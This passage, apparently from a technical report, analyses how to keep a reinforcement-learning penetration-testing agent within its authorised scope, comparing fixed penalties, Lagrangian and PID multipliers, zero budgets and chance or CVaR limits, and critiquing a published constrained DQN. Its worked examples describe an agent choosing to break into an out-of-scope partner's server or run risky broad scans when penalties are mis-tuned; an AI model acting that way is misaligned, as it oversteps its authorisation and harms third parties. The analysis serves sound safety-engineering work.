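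Strong duality also relies on randomised policies. If the agent has to be deterministic, it can earn at most 60 with a budget of 0.1, while the dual still gives 63.5. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) explains that the usual proof fails here because the frequencies produced by deterministic policies do not form a convex set, so the average of two may not match any deterministic policy. The paper uses a different proof to show strong duality for a class of continuous problems, but the partner example has just two routes and a gap of 3.5.

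Neural networks add another approximation. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε in every state, the frequencies, scaled to sum to 1, change by at most ε/(1 − γ) in total. With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 0.1, which is large if the budget is 0. The usual output layer of a policy network gives every action a probability above zero. Such a network can make scope violations very rare but cannot meet a budget of exactly 0 unless something else removes the forbidden actions.

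### The exact-penalty threshold in general

Let J₀ be the highest reward that any policy with zero cost can earn. A policy π with a positive cost loses to the best zero-cost policy when J_r(π) − w · J_c(π) < J₀, which means w > (J_r(π) − J₀)/J_c(π). The weight has to satisfy this for every violating policy, so the threshold is

w* = the largest value of (J_r(π) − J₀)/J_c(π) over all policies with J_c(π) > 0.

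The threshold is the most extra reward that any policy gets per unit of extra cost. In the partner example, it is (95 − 60)/1 = 35. In a network with finitely many states and actions, the threshold is finite because every ordinary reinforcement learning problem of this kind has a deterministic optimal policy, and there are only finitely many deterministic policies to check.

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove a similar result for deterministic systems, including continuous ones, where a controller must avoid a set of failure states. If failure follows within a bounded time once it has become unavoidable, there is a finite penalty above which every optimal controller is safe and performs as well as any safe controller can. With a budget of 0, a sufficiently large penalty and a constraint therefore give the same policy.

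The weight given by the formula can be large. Suppose the agent can scan a whole block of addresses or check hosts one at a time. The broad scan saves 5 points of effort but has a 1% chance of touching an off-scope host. The extra reward is 5 and the extra cost is 0.01, so the weight must be above 500 to prevent the scan. That is 14 times the threshold for the partner's server, although a stray scan is a much smaller offence than a break-in. If the chance of contact were 0.1%, the weight would have to be above 5,000. With the weight of 50 that kept the agent off the partner's server, the scan's average penalty is only half a point, so the agent would still choose it to save 5.

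Rare contact is also hard to learn from. In a batch of 100 episodes with the broad scan, there is a 37% chance that no scan touches an off-scope host, and the scan then appears to gain 5 points at no risk. In the other batches, usually one or two episodes lose 500 points each. According to *CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained policy training, large penalty coefficients can amplify the variance of the gradient (the estimate that training uses to improve the policy) and make the agent overly conservative. With a budget of 0, any scan with a positive chance of contact breaks the constraint however much effort it saves, so a constrained method does not have to work out the ratio. But it has to estimate the average cost from the same batches, and it would measure a cost of 0 in 37% of them.

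A delay between a violation and its cost also raises the threshold. Massiani and colleagues' bound grows exponentially with the time to failure, so the necessary penalty can be very large for an agent that discounts the future heavily. Suppose the reward for using the partner's server arrives immediately and the cost arrives 20 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.95, the cost is multiplied by 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, which raises the threshold from 35 to about 98. With a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is about 288. An audit that finds violations only at the end of a long episode would create this kind of delay.

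False alarms limit how large the weight can be. Suppose the detector wrongly flags one in ten episodes of permitted work, close to the rate for ScopeBench's judge. The in-scope route then scores 60 − 0.1w, and above a weight of 600 the agent does best by doing nothing. The weight must therefore be above 500 to stop the broad scan and below 600 to keep the agent working. After the hardening, the in-scope route scores 30 − 0.1w, the upper limit falls to 300, and no weight does both. A budget of 0.1 doesn't keep the agent in scope either. On the hardened network, an agent that uses the broad scan in ten episodes out of eleven and does nothing in the other stays within the budget and earns 31.8, compared with 30 for taking the in-scope route in every episode.

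The formula takes the largest ratio over all policies, including detours the designer never imagined. A weak training run may not find the policy that sets the threshold, so a penalty weight that is too low can look adequate for a long time. Training harder makes the agent more likely to find that policy.

### Is a constraint only a penalty with the right weight?

It is possible to argue from all this that constraints add nothing to penalties:

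1. By strong duality, there is a multiplier λ* at which the best policy within the budget also maximises J_r − λ* · J_c.
2. J_r − λ* · J_c is the objective of ordinary training with a fixed penalty weight.
3. The designer can set w to λ*.
4. So training with a fixed penalty can do whatever training with a constraint can do.

The claim about duality is true if the agent may act at random and the policy network is flexible enough, and the Lagrangian is an ordinary penalised reward. Paternain and colleagues accept part of the argument. They conclude that budgets and weights give the same set of best trade-offs, but prefer the constraint because it is often much simpler to specify. The argument's problems are its assumption that the designer can set the right weight and its final step.

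The multiplier comes from solving the constrained problem, so a designer who knows it has already solved that problem. Otherwise, the designer has to guess the penalty weight. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues against fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements in deep learning, describes a search for the weight that would make half of a neural network's parameters zero. The search took seven complete training runs, two to bracket the weight and five to narrow it down.

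When the budget is 0, a penalty can give the same policy as a constraint if its weight is high enough, and an upper bound on the weight needed is often easy to find. In the partner example, the target is worth 100, so no detour can gain more than 100. Any weight above 100 therefore keeps the agent off the partner's server, however thoroughly the client hardens its hosts. The designer who chose 50 could have avoided the problem by using this bound.

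This reply works for violations that are certain, such as logging in to the partner's server, but it is much weaker for rare ones. If the agent can choose a policy with only a 1% chance of contact, the same reasoning gives a weight of 10,000. That weight is correct in theory, but Massiani and colleagues warn that an arbitrarily large penalty can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best, but finding it still requires knowing the threshold.

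The right weight also changes with the problem. Hardening the client's hosts raised it from 35 to 65, and doubling the value of the target would raise it from 35 to 70. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) observe in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that the pressure towards higher cost changes as the agent learns, so the right weight can change even within one training run. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) tried the same fixed weights on six simulated robots that had to keep their average motor torque below 25%. A weight of 0.1 kept four robots within the limit, but the other two reached 28.5% and 32.8%. On one of the four, it also cut the reward from about 2,990 to roughly zero.

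A budget is easier to transfer between networks than a penalty because it is measured in violations. But an agent trained with a positive budget can still exceed it when the mix of networks changes. Suppose half the training networks have hardened hosts and the budget is 0.1 violations per episode, averaged over all of them. The agent gains 65 from a violation on a hardened network and 35 on the others, so the best policy violates the scope in 20% of episodes on hardened networks and never elsewhere. A company that used this agent only on hardened networks would see twice the violations that the budget allowed. With a budget of 0, the mix makes no difference, as long as training covered each type of network.

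Even a designer who knew λ* exactly could get the wrong policy. With a budget of 0.1 and a weight of 35, staying in scope and using the partner's server both score 60, as does every mixture of the two. The policy that violates the scope in 10% of episodes therefore maximises the penalised reward, but so does the one that violates it in every episode, and the reward gives training no basis for choosing between them. The argument's final step fails because duality guarantees only that the best constrained policy maximises the penalised reward, not that every policy that maximises it respects the budget.

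In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) describe an agent that moves between a middle region and two outer ones. It must spend at least a third of its time in each outer region and otherwise as much time as possible in the middle. If both penalty weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time in the middle, too much to meet both constraints. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in the corresponding outer region permanently. If both are exactly 1, every policy scores the same. The best policy for the constrained problem tosses a coin at each step, and no fixed weights make it the only top-scoring policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that the weights have to keep changing while the agent is in use, not only during training, when Lagrangian methods adjust them.

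These ties are a problem when the budget is positive. When the budget is 0 and the weight is above the threshold, every policy that maximises the penalised reward stays in scope, so the argument still holds in the case that matters most for a penetration test.

A penalty of a different shape can also remove the ties. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, charge only for the part of the average cost that exceeds the budget:

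J_r(π) − κ · max(0, J_c(π) − d).

If the agent uses the partner's server in a share θ of episodes, with d = 0.1 and κ = 50, its score rises from 60 at θ = 0 to 63.5 at θ = 0.1, then falls to 50 at θ = 1. The best policy is now unique and uses the budget exactly. Zhang and colleagues prove, for each policy update, that the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions if κ is at least the largest multiplier. In the partner example κ must be strictly larger, because at κ = 35 every share from 0.1 to 1 scores 63.5. Zhang and colleagues also show that the possible error from using data collected by the previous policy grows in proportion to κ, so κ can also be too large.

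Squaring the excess gives a smoother penalty but doesn't work as well. In the example, the best share becomes 0.1 + 17.5/κ, which is 27.5% of episodes at κ = 100 and 11.75% at κ = 1,000. With a budget of 0 and κ = 1,000, the agent would still use the partner's server in 1.75% of episodes. *CSPO* states that smooth penalties usually match the constraint exactly only as the weight goes to infinity.

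Neither of these deducts a fixed amount for each action. The penalty for one more violation depends on how often the policy violates the scope in other episodes, so training has to measure the average cost and compare it with a budget, as a constrained method does.

Ramirez and colleagues have another objection, which would apply even if the weight were known and stable. Unlike a weight, a constraint specifies the required level, so anyone can check whether the agent meets it. Lowering a weight can pass for routine tuning. In the partner example, changing w from 50 to 30 takes the agent from no violations to a violation in every episode, but a reviewer reading the training configuration would see only a smaller number. Changing the budget from 0 to 0.1 does much less damage, yet it is clearly permission to break the scope. Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for matters of preference,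 but an authorised scope is not a matter of preference.

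## Lagrangian methods and a constrained penetration-testing agent

For small networks, the linear program can find the best policy within the budget exactly, but it needs a full model of the network and a variable for every state-action pair. For larger networks, the usual approach is to learn the policy and the Lagrange multiplier together. The agent trains for a while with the multiplier fixed. The training program then counts the violations and raises the multiplier if they exceed the budget or lowers it if they fall below. Researchers call this a Lagrangian or primal-dual method, with the policy as the primal variable and the multiplier as the dual variable.

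### One round of training

The program stores a policy, a multiplier λ and two critics, which are neural networks that predict what will follow from a given state. In the standard design, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, one critic predicts reward and the other predicts cost. A round has four steps:

1. The agent runs a batch of episodes with its current policy, and the environment returns a reward and a cost after every action.
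2. Each critic adjusts its predictions to the new data.
3. For each action, the program works out two advantages. The reward advantage A_r is the reward that followed the action minus what the policy earns on average from that state. The cost advantage A_c is the same difference for cost. The program then makes actions with a high A_r − λ · A_c more likely.
4. The program averages the total cost per episode, C, over recent episodes and sets λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d)), where d is the budget and η is a small learning rate.

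In the earlier example, using the partner's server earns 95 at a cost of 1, while the in-scope route earns 60 at no cost. An agent that picks each route half the time earns 77.5 on average at an average cost of 0.5. Using the partner's server therefore has a reward advantage of 17.5 and a cost advantage of 0.5, so step 3 makes the agent more likely to use it when λ is below 35 and less likely when λ is above 35.

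The budget d appears only in step 4, because λ · d is the same for every policy. Agents with budgets of 0 and 100 therefore learn in the same way until their multipliers differ.

Some methods use a single critic, trained on r − λc. Stooke and colleagues keep separate reward and cost critics because λ may change quickly, which would make a combined critic's predictions out of date. Errors in the cost critic do more harm if the program also uses its predictions in step 4, because the errors then distort both the policy and the multiplier. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) reports that this bias prevented the agent from learning safe policies. The researchers fixed this by calculating λ from the real, undiscounted cost of each training episode.

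A large λ makes the policy updates large too, which can destabilise training. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) avoid this in *Value constrained model-free continuous control* by training on a weighted average of reward and cost. Stooke and colleagues achieve the same effect by dividing the combined objective by 1 + λ. But the weight on reward shrinks as λ grows. At λ = 66, it is 1/67, or about 1.5%, so an agent that hasn't yet learned its task will learn it slowly.

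### Overshoot and oscillation

Tessler and colleagues prove that an algorithm of this kind converges if the critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly, and the multiplier λ slowest, so that the policy has nearly adapted to the current λ before λ changes. They also assume that an agent reducing its cost step by step cannot get stuck at a policy that is still over the budget. Stooke and colleagues point out that with a slow multiplier, the agent may violate the constraint for many rounds before the penalty takes full effect.

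A small calculation shows what happens when λ changes too quickly. Suppose the route through the partner's server outscores the in-scope route by 35 − λ points, and each round changes the share of episodes that use that server by the same number of percentage points, keeping it between 0 and 100%. The budget is 0.1, η is 10, and the agent starts with a share of 50% and λ = 0.

| Round | Episodes using the partner's server | λ after the round |
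|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 7.5 |
| 5 | 100% | 43.5 |
| 9 | 24% | 63.7 |
| 10 | 0% | 62.7 |
| 38 | 0% | 34.7 |
| 48 | 20% | 35.4 |
| 58 | 0% | 34.5 |

The multiplier λ passes 35 in round 5, but by then the agent is using the partner's server in every episode, and it takes five more rounds to stop while λ climbs to almost twice the correct value. λ then falls by only 1 per round, so the agent stays away from the server for 29 rounds, although the budget would let it earn a little more by using it sometimes. After that, the share of episodes that use the server swings between 0 and 20% about every 20 rounds. The average share is close to the budget, but the designer has to stop training at a particular round, and the policy in any one round is usually wrong.

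Stooke and colleagues explain the swings using control engineering. The multiplier adds up past violations, which makes it an integral controller. A badly tuned integral controller oscillates because it keeps correcting until the accumulated error is gone. In their experiments with simulated robots, the cost overshot or oscillated in most environments. On a four-legged robot, a multiplier that learned fast enough removed the cost oscillations, but the multiplier itself swung between extremes from round to round and the robot earned less reward.

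Calculating the best λ exactly in each round would be even worse. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the Lagrangian of a fixed policy is linear in λ. It is therefore lowest at λ = 0 when the cost is under the budget and at the largest permitted λ when the cost is over it, so the exact solution jumps between these two values when the cost crosses the budget.

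The starting value of λ matters most for an agent that already has some skill. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024) covers policies trained first on recorded data and then in the environment. If λ starts too low, the agent commits extensive violations, and if it starts too high, the agent avoids the high-reward actions it needs to explore and training stalls.

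### Methods that change the update

**PID control** adds two terms to the integral one. Let Δ = C − d be the current excess, I the running total of past excesses (never below 0), and ∂ the rise in cost since the previous round, or 0 if the cost fell. Stooke and colleagues set

λ = max(0, K_P · Δ + K_I · I + K_D · ∂).

With K_P = K_D = 0 this is the ordinary method. The proportional term K_P reacts at once to the size of the violation, and the derivative term K_D reacts to a rising cost, even one still under budget. In the example, adding K_P = 50 raises λ to 45 after the first round. The share then falls steadily and comes within two points of 10% by round 13, and λ never exceeds 46.5. Stooke and colleagues found that the proportional term removed most oscillations over a wide range of learning rates, and that the derivative term prevented overshoot.

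They also rescaled the cost gradient to match the size of the reward gradient. Training then ran almost identically when they multiplied or divided all rewards by 10, which would help an attack agent trained on networks whose targets have very different values.

**Reward-constrained policy optimisation**, the method of Tessler and colleagues, deducts λ · c from the reward at each step and needs only one critic. It guides the policy with a discounted cost, which a critic can learn, but updates λ from the real constraint, measured over whole episodes. An attack agent could do the same, using a cost for each off-scope action to guide the policy and the share of tests containing any violation to update λ. In a simulated rover task where shorter paths passed more rocks, the method learned faster and more steadily than the plain primal-dual approach. It still updates λ by integration, so it can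 overshoot.

**Constrained policy optimisation (CPO)**, from 2017, applies the cost budget within each update instead of building up a multiplier over the rounds. Each update looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that are close to the current one and have a predicted cost within the budget. The predicted cost is the current policy's cost plus the new policy's expected cost advantages, and it is accurate only for small policy changes. In theory, the policy then nearly satisfies the constraint in every round, but in practice the updates require a lot of computation. The predictions also come from the current policy's episodes, so they contain no information about an off-scope host that the agent has never contacted.

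**Augmented Lagrangian methods** keep the multiplier λ and add a penalty on the squared excess, (κ/2) · max(0, C − d)². While the cost is over the budget, the penalty affects the policy like raising λ by κ · (C − d), so it damps oscillation much as a proportional term does. A squared penalty alone can't bring the excess to 0, but the combination can, because λ still penalizes cost as the squared penalty vanishes.

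**CSPO**, from June 2026, makes the extra push depend on how sensitive the cost is to changes in the policy. The policy update uses an effective multiplier

λ + α · w · max(0, C − d), with w = 1/‖∇C‖²,

where ‖∇C‖ is the steepness of the cost as the policy's parameters change. Where the cost is steep, a small change removes the violation and a strong push would overshoot, so w is small. Where the cost is flat, w is large. The setting α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the violation that an update aims to remove.

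*CSPO* compares these methods on nine simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25 and five runs each. Its own method kept the average cost under the limit on all nine, and had the best return among the methods that kept to the limit on all four navigation tasks. The results for the others are mixed:

- CPO exceeded the limit on several tasks, with a cost of 33.3 on one navigation task and 28.1 for a hopping robot.
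- PID control earned 6.4 on a navigation task where the plain Lagrangian method earned 21.8, although on the hopping robot it earned 1,579 against 607.
- CSPO earned 2,008 on a running robot, where PID control earned 2,798 within the same limit.

Settings may explain some of this, since PID control has three gains to tune. But the comparison doesn't support a general ranking, and all the tasks have frequent costs and a generous limit, whereas scope violations are rarer and their limit is normally 0. *CSPO* acknowledges that the gradient of a sparse cost is noisy, which makes w less reliable. Its analysis also assumes Slater's condition, which fails when the limit is 0.

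### A budget of zero

If d = 0, the update becomes λ ← λ + ηC. Because a cost is never negative, λ can never fall. It equals its starting value plus η times the sum of the average costs of all rounds so far, so every violation in training raises it permanently. Kushwaha and colleagues note that with a positive budget, the update lowers the penalty when the policy meets the constraint with slack. This can't happen with a budget of 0, which leaves no slack.

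In the example, an agent with a budget of 0 and η = 10 stops using the partner's server in round 10, and λ stays at 66.4 from then on. This does no harm because the in-scope route has a cost of exactly 0, so it scores 60 at any λ.

λ can grow too large when permitted work also has a small expected cost. If the detector wrongly flags one in ten episodes of permitted work, each round on the in-scope route raises λ by 1. After about 530 more rounds, λ passes 600, the weight above which the agent does best by attempting nothing. An idle agent triggers no alarms, so λ stops rising, but it doesn't fall either. Repairing the detector at that point wouldn't help by itself, because λ would stay where it is and the cost critic would get no new data on permitted work.

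*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) describes the limiting case, where no policy starting from a given state can satisfy the constraint. The excess is then always positive and drives that state's multiplier to infinity. If the detector raises false alarms, no policy that does any work can satisfy the constraint, so the same thing happens.

Exploration can have the same effect. Some of the agent's early random actions touch off-scope hosts, so λ rises before the agent has learned the permitted route well enough to earn much reward from it. A cost critic that confuses permitted hosts with forbidden ones adds to the problem, because λ multiplies its errors. An error of 0.05 violations on a permitted action deducts 3.3 points at λ = 66.4 and 30 points at λ = 600.

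The designer cannot avoid this by ruling out early violations. *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization* (2020) explains that a learner with no prior information about the constraint cannot satisfy it from the start, since the environment reveals a cost only after the agent has acted. In the example, the agent gains from attacking the partner's server until λ reaches 35. With η = 10 and λ starting at 0, that takes the equivalent of 3.5 rounds in which every episode contains a violation. Starting λ at 100, the value of the target, would remove the incentive from the first round, but it would also put λ 100 points closer to the freezing point.

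Capping λ is another option, and Tessler and colleagues include a cap in their algorithm. The cap has to be high enough for the cost to outweigh any reward. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives a sufficient value,

R_max / ((1 − γ) · γᵀ · H · P),

where R_max is the largest reward, T the point in the episode at which the cost arrives, H the smallest difference between two costs, and P the smallest probability of reaching a state. With a reward of 100, γ = 0.99, a violation at step 100 with probability 0.01, and H = 1, the cap is about 2.7 million. That is thousands of times the value at which the agent in the example gives up. A cap between 35 and 600 would suit the example, but λ would climb to the cap and stay there, and the method would become a fixed penalty whose weight the designer had to choose.

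PID control helps only partly. Its proportional and derivative terms return to 0 when the violations stop, but the integral term can't fall if the budget is 0. With K_P = 50, the agent in the example commits about half as many violations in training, and λ settles at 35.04. That is barely above the threshold, so any change in the network that makes the partner's server more attractive would bring the violations back. The plain method's overshoot happened to leave a margin.

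Bohez and colleagues train a neural network that outputs a separate multiplier for each state. For an attack agent, λ could then be high where an off-scope host is within reach and low elsewhere, so early mistakes in one part of the target network would do less to discourage work in another. They demonstrated this on simulated robots. Because the neural network generalises across states, a high multiplier learned at one host might still carry over to similar-looking hosts.

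Bohez and colleagues also reverse the problem, minimising cost subject to a minimum level of success. This makes sense for energy use but not for scope. If the agent can succeed in only 60% of episodes using the client's hosts and the designer requires 80%, it has to use the partner's server in 57% of episodes.

### A constrained attack agent: Cai and colleagues

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) made the closest published attempt to train an attack agent in this way in *Multi-Objective Policy Optimization for Effective and Cost-Conscious Penetration Testing*. They wanted the agent to break into networks with fewer actions, so that tests would take less time and be harder to detect.

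A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates the total reward that will follow each available action, and an ordinary DQN agent picks the action with the highest estimate. Cai and colleagues extended this by training one network for reward, Q_R, and a second for cost, Q_C. Their agent picks the action with the highest Q_R(s, a) − λ · Q_C(s, a) in both training and evaluation. Every action has a cost of 1. The agent receives a reward only for a successful penetration, and the paper gives its size as 100 in one place and 200 in another. λ starts at 1, and the algorithm updates it after each episode with a learning rate of 0.001.

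The team used three NASim scenarios. "Gen" is a minimal network with some randomness, "small" has more routes between machines, and "hard" has a complex zone structure and several privilege-escalation goals. Training lasted 50,000 steps on gen and 100,000 on the other two, with three runs on each. There was no separate test phase, and the results describe the agents while they were still learning. The comparison methods were a random agent, a rule-based agent modelled on common penetration-testing tools, and an ordinary DQN. On the hard scenario the averages were:

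| | Random | Rule-based | DQN | Constrained DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 1,372 | 989 | 616 | 7,535 |
| Penetration paths | 1,370 | 987 | 513 | 7,515 |
| Unique paths | 685 | 987 | 465 | 4,462 |
| Average cost | 145.8 | 203.5 | 321.9 | 23.9 |
| Published success rate | 0.685% | 0.987% | 0.465% | 4.462% |

The constrained agent's average cost was 88% below the rule-based agent's and 93% below the DQN's. Its cost was also the lowest on the other scenarios, at 23.2 on gen, against 52.5 for the best alternative, and 125.4 on small, against 314.5. Because its episodes were shorter, it completed many more in the same number of steps. Cai and colleagues also grouped the paths by similarity and found 478 clusters for their agent on hard, compared with 40 for the DQN and 8 for the rule-based agent.

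The paper defines the success rate as unique paths divided by episodes, but its published figures are unique paths divided by training steps. The constrained agent's 4.462%, for example, is 4,462 unique paths divided by 100,000 steps. Under the paper's definition, the rates are 99.8% for the rule-based agent, 75.5% for the DQN, 59% for the constrained DQN and 50% for the random agent, so the constrained agent no longer leads.

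An agent that breaks in twice by the same route scores only once, so neither version measures how often an agent succeeds. If each penetration path is one successful episode, as seems likely from the numbers, the constrained, random and rule-based agents all succeeded in more than 99% of episodes and the DQN in 83%. The constrained agent was much quicker than the random and rule-based agents but, on this assumption, no more reliable.

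The absolute numbers in the cost column are also doubtful. The random agent ran 1,372 episodes in 100,000 steps, or 73 steps per episode, but its reported cost is exactly twice that. The other methods' costs are nearly twice what their episode counts imply, so the ranking still holds.

The alternatives were also weak. On the hard scenario, the random agent needed fewer actions than the rule-based agent and less than half as many as the DQN, so the DQN had apparently learned very little in 100,000 steps.

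Comparison with these baselines can't show that the adaptive multiplier helped. Cai and colleagues announce a comparison with six safe reinforcement learning methods, but their results table includes none of them, nor an agent with a fixed penalty. NASim applies a fixed penalty by default, because its reward subtracts the cost of each action. Schwartz set that cost at 1 for scans and exploits in his original experiments. An ordinary DQN trained on that reward has a penalty weight of 1, which is also the constrained agent's initial λ. Cai and colleagues describe their DQN as maximising returns alone, so the table compares an agent penalised for each action with one that apparently isn't.

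### Why the constraint does not hold the agent to a limit

The usual step 4 compares the cost with a budget. Cai and colleagues compare each episode's cost C_k with the average of all episodes so far:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C_k − C̄)).

This rule does not include the cost limit d. An agent with the same cost in every episode keeps the same λ, whether that cost is 20 or 2,000. If costs are falling, most episodes are below the historical average, and λ falls as well. Suppose the cost is 80 for the first 500 episodes and 20 from then on. With the published learning rate, λ drops from 1 to 0 within about 17 episodes of the change, after which costs no longer reduce the agent's reward. If costs rise again, so does λ.

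The rule therefore penalises the agent for incurring higher costs than it did in the past. Cai and colleagues report positive correlations between λ and cost in all three scenarios (0.30, 0.61 and 0.24) as evidence that λ guides the agent. But the rule raises λ whenever an episode's cost is above average, so a positive correlation would be likely even if λ had no influence on the agent's choices.

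The second departure is in how Q_C learns. A Q-network trains towards a target, which is the immediate reward or cost plus the discounted estimate for the next state. For the reward, the ordinary target uses the highest estimate over the next actions, since the agent will pick the best one. Cai and colleagues use the highest estimate for cost as well:

y_C = c + γ · max Q_C(s′, a′).

Q_C then predicts the cost of an agent that maximizes cost. If each action costs 1 and the agent can always make another scan, it never finishes, so the estimate for every action that doesn't end the episode tends to 1/(1 − γ), or 100 for γ = 0.99. This holds whether the action is on the shortest route to the target or is a pointless scan.

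The agent may have found short routes anyway because the cost network worked as an incentive to explore. Its estimates would start near 0 and rise for each action the agent tried, so subtracting them would push the agent towards actions it had tried less often. That would fit the large number of distinct paths, and a fixed cost per action could have the same effect. The paper has no experiment that separates these explanations.

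Both departures would make a scope constraint ineffective, though neither matters much for an agent that only needs to be quick. If the cost counted contacts with off-scope hosts, an agent that contacted the partner's server once in every episode would have a steady cost, and λ would stay at 1, far below the 35 needed to stop it.

The target for Q_C would also mislead the agent. If an off-scope host stays within reach, an agent that maximizes cost could attack it at every step, so Q_C would be about 100 for a violation and 99 for a permitted scan. The correct values for an agent that stays in scope are 1 and 0. The two actions still differ by 1, but any action that ends the episode now appears to incur about 99 less cost than continuing. With λ = 2, that difference outweighs a reward of 100, so an agent that could stop would do so immediately.

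The cost as published can push the agent out of scope. In the three-machine network introduced at the start, attacking the records server directly takes 5 attempts on average, while going through the supplier's out-of-scope machine takes 2.5. With a cost of 1 per action, the out-of-scope route has an expected penalty 2.5λ lower, so raising the multiplier λ increases the agent's incentive to violate scope.

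### Turning it into a scope constraint

The two-network design could serve as a scope constraint after some changes:

1. **Cost.** Set c = 1 for each action that targets an off-scope host or starts from one, and 0 otherwise. The time spent can stay in the reward as a deduction of 1 per action, as in NASim.
2. **State.** Give the agent a flag for each host that shows whether it is authorised. *DYNAS* (2026), a penetration-testing simulator with an active defence, provides the equivalent for detection. It shows the agent each host's accumulated detection level and alert threshold, on the grounds that an agent can't learn to be stealthy from a penalty that corresponds to nothing it can observe.
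3. **Targets.** Train both networks on the next action that the agent would really choose. If a* is the action with the highest Q_R(s′, a′) − λ · Q_C(s′, a′), the targets are y_R = r + γQ_R(s′, a*) and y_C = c + γQ_C(s′, a*).
4. **Multiplier.** Use λ ← max(0, λ + η(C̄ − d)), where C̄ is the average undiscounted number of violations over recent episodes and d is a fixed budget.
5. **Starting value.** Start λ above the most that a violation can gain. With λ = 1 and η = 0.001, an agent that violated the scope once in every episode would need 34,000 episodes to raise λ to 35, and the constrained DQN completed only 7,535 on the hard scenario.
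6. **Scenarios.** Place off-scope hosts on the shortest routes and vary them between episodes, so that the agent has a reason to cross the boundary and has to read the flags.
7. **Evaluation.** After training, on networks the agent has not seen, report the share of episodes that reach the target and, separately, the share with any violation. Include an agent with a fixed penalty on the same cost.

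If the budget is 0, the fourth change again results in a multiplier that never falls, so the designer would also need a cap or separate multipliers for different states.

Even the corrected Q_C predicts an average over everything that might happen after an action. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) argues that such averages assign credit poorly because they don't identify which sequence of events broke the limit. Its version of DQN adds the cost accumulated so far to the state and applies the penalty to the individual reward. An attack agent's state would then show whether it had already left scope in the current episode. But the researchers say the size of the penalty may need tuning for each environment, which is the problem the multiplier was meant to solve.

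Searches of preprints up to October 2026 found no study that trains an attack agent with a cost for off-scope hosts, though one may exist in conference proceedings or company reports that the searches didn't cover. Caldwell and colleagues measure scope violations but don't train on them, and recent training studies penalise other things. In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026), the agent earns 100 points for stealing the target data and loses 1 per step, 10 for a failed action and 5 for a false positive. The attacker in *The MAL Simulator* (2026) earns points for reading and modifying data and loses 1 for other steps, so a shorter route through someone else's machine would save it points.

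*Exposing Surveillance Detection Routes via Reinforcement Learning, Attack Graphs, and Cyber Terrain* (2022) is the nearest match, and it attaches penalties to particular hosts. Its agent explores a network while avoiding machines that defenders are likely to watch closely, such as firewalls and VPN servers. The researchers compared penalty scales of 1, 3 and 11. The agent exploited more of the heavily penalised hosts at the lowest scale and took the most direct path available at the highest. Penalising hosts can therefore change an attack agent's route, at least in simulation. But the scales were fixed in advance, without a budget, and the penalties were based on the risk of detection, so a poorly monitored supplier's machine would carry little or no penalty even if it were out of scope.

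## Constraints on averages, on bad episodes and on every action

A budget on the average cost does not determine how violations are spread over the tests. Suppose one agent touches one off-scope host in 10% of its tests, and another touches ten in 1% of its tests. If the cost is the number of off-scope hosts touched, both have an expected cost of 0.1 per test. Both therefore meet a budget of 0.1 and exceed a budget of 0.09, although a client would hardly consider them equivalent.

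The term "hard constraint" is used for several different guarantees. Let C be the number of off-scope hosts that the agent touches in one test.

- A limit on the expected cost, E[C] ≤ d, guarantees an average over many tests and nothing about any single test.
- A chance constraint, P(C > d) ≤ α, limits how often a test exceeds the budget. With d = 0 it limits the share of tests with any violation, but a test that does go wrong can go wrong by any amount.
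- A limit on the conditional value at risk (CVaR) applies to the average cost of the worst tests, for example the worst 5%.
- An almost-sure constraint, P(C ≤ d) = 1, means that no test exceeds the budget, however unlucky the agent is.
- A filter on each action removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. It guarantees only that the agent takes no action that the filter recognises as forbidden.

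| Limit | One host in 10% of tests | Ten hosts in 1% of tests |
|---|---|---|
| On average, at most 0.1 hosts per test | 0.1, accepted | 0.1, accepted |
| Any contact in at most 5% of tests | 10%, rejected | 1%, accepted |
| At most 1 host on average in the worst 5% of tests | 1, accepted | 2, rejected |
| Never more than 1 host | accepted | rejected |
| Never any host | rejected | rejected |

A filter that recognised every off-scope host would make both agents' violations impossible.

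The CVaR figures depend heavily on the share of tests the designer looks at. The second agent's worst 5% of tests are 1% with ten contacts and 4% with none, which averages 2 contacts. Both agents average 1 over the worst 10%, but over the worst 1% the first agent averages 1 and the second averages 10. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* uses the name CVaR for a different quantity, the expected excess over the budget. With a budget of one host, that excess is 0 for the first agent and 0.09 for the second. With a budget of 0, the excess equals the cost, so the constraint becomes a limit on the average again.

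If an agent has a 1% chance of a violation per test, the chance of at least one violation over 100 independent tests is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Keeping that chance below 5% requires a rate of about 0.05% per test, and a designer would need about 5,800 evaluation tests in a row without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low. Real tests may not be independent. If the agent goes out of scope whenever it encounters a layout that one client in a hundred uses, that client gets a violation in every test.

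### Carrying the remaining budget in the state

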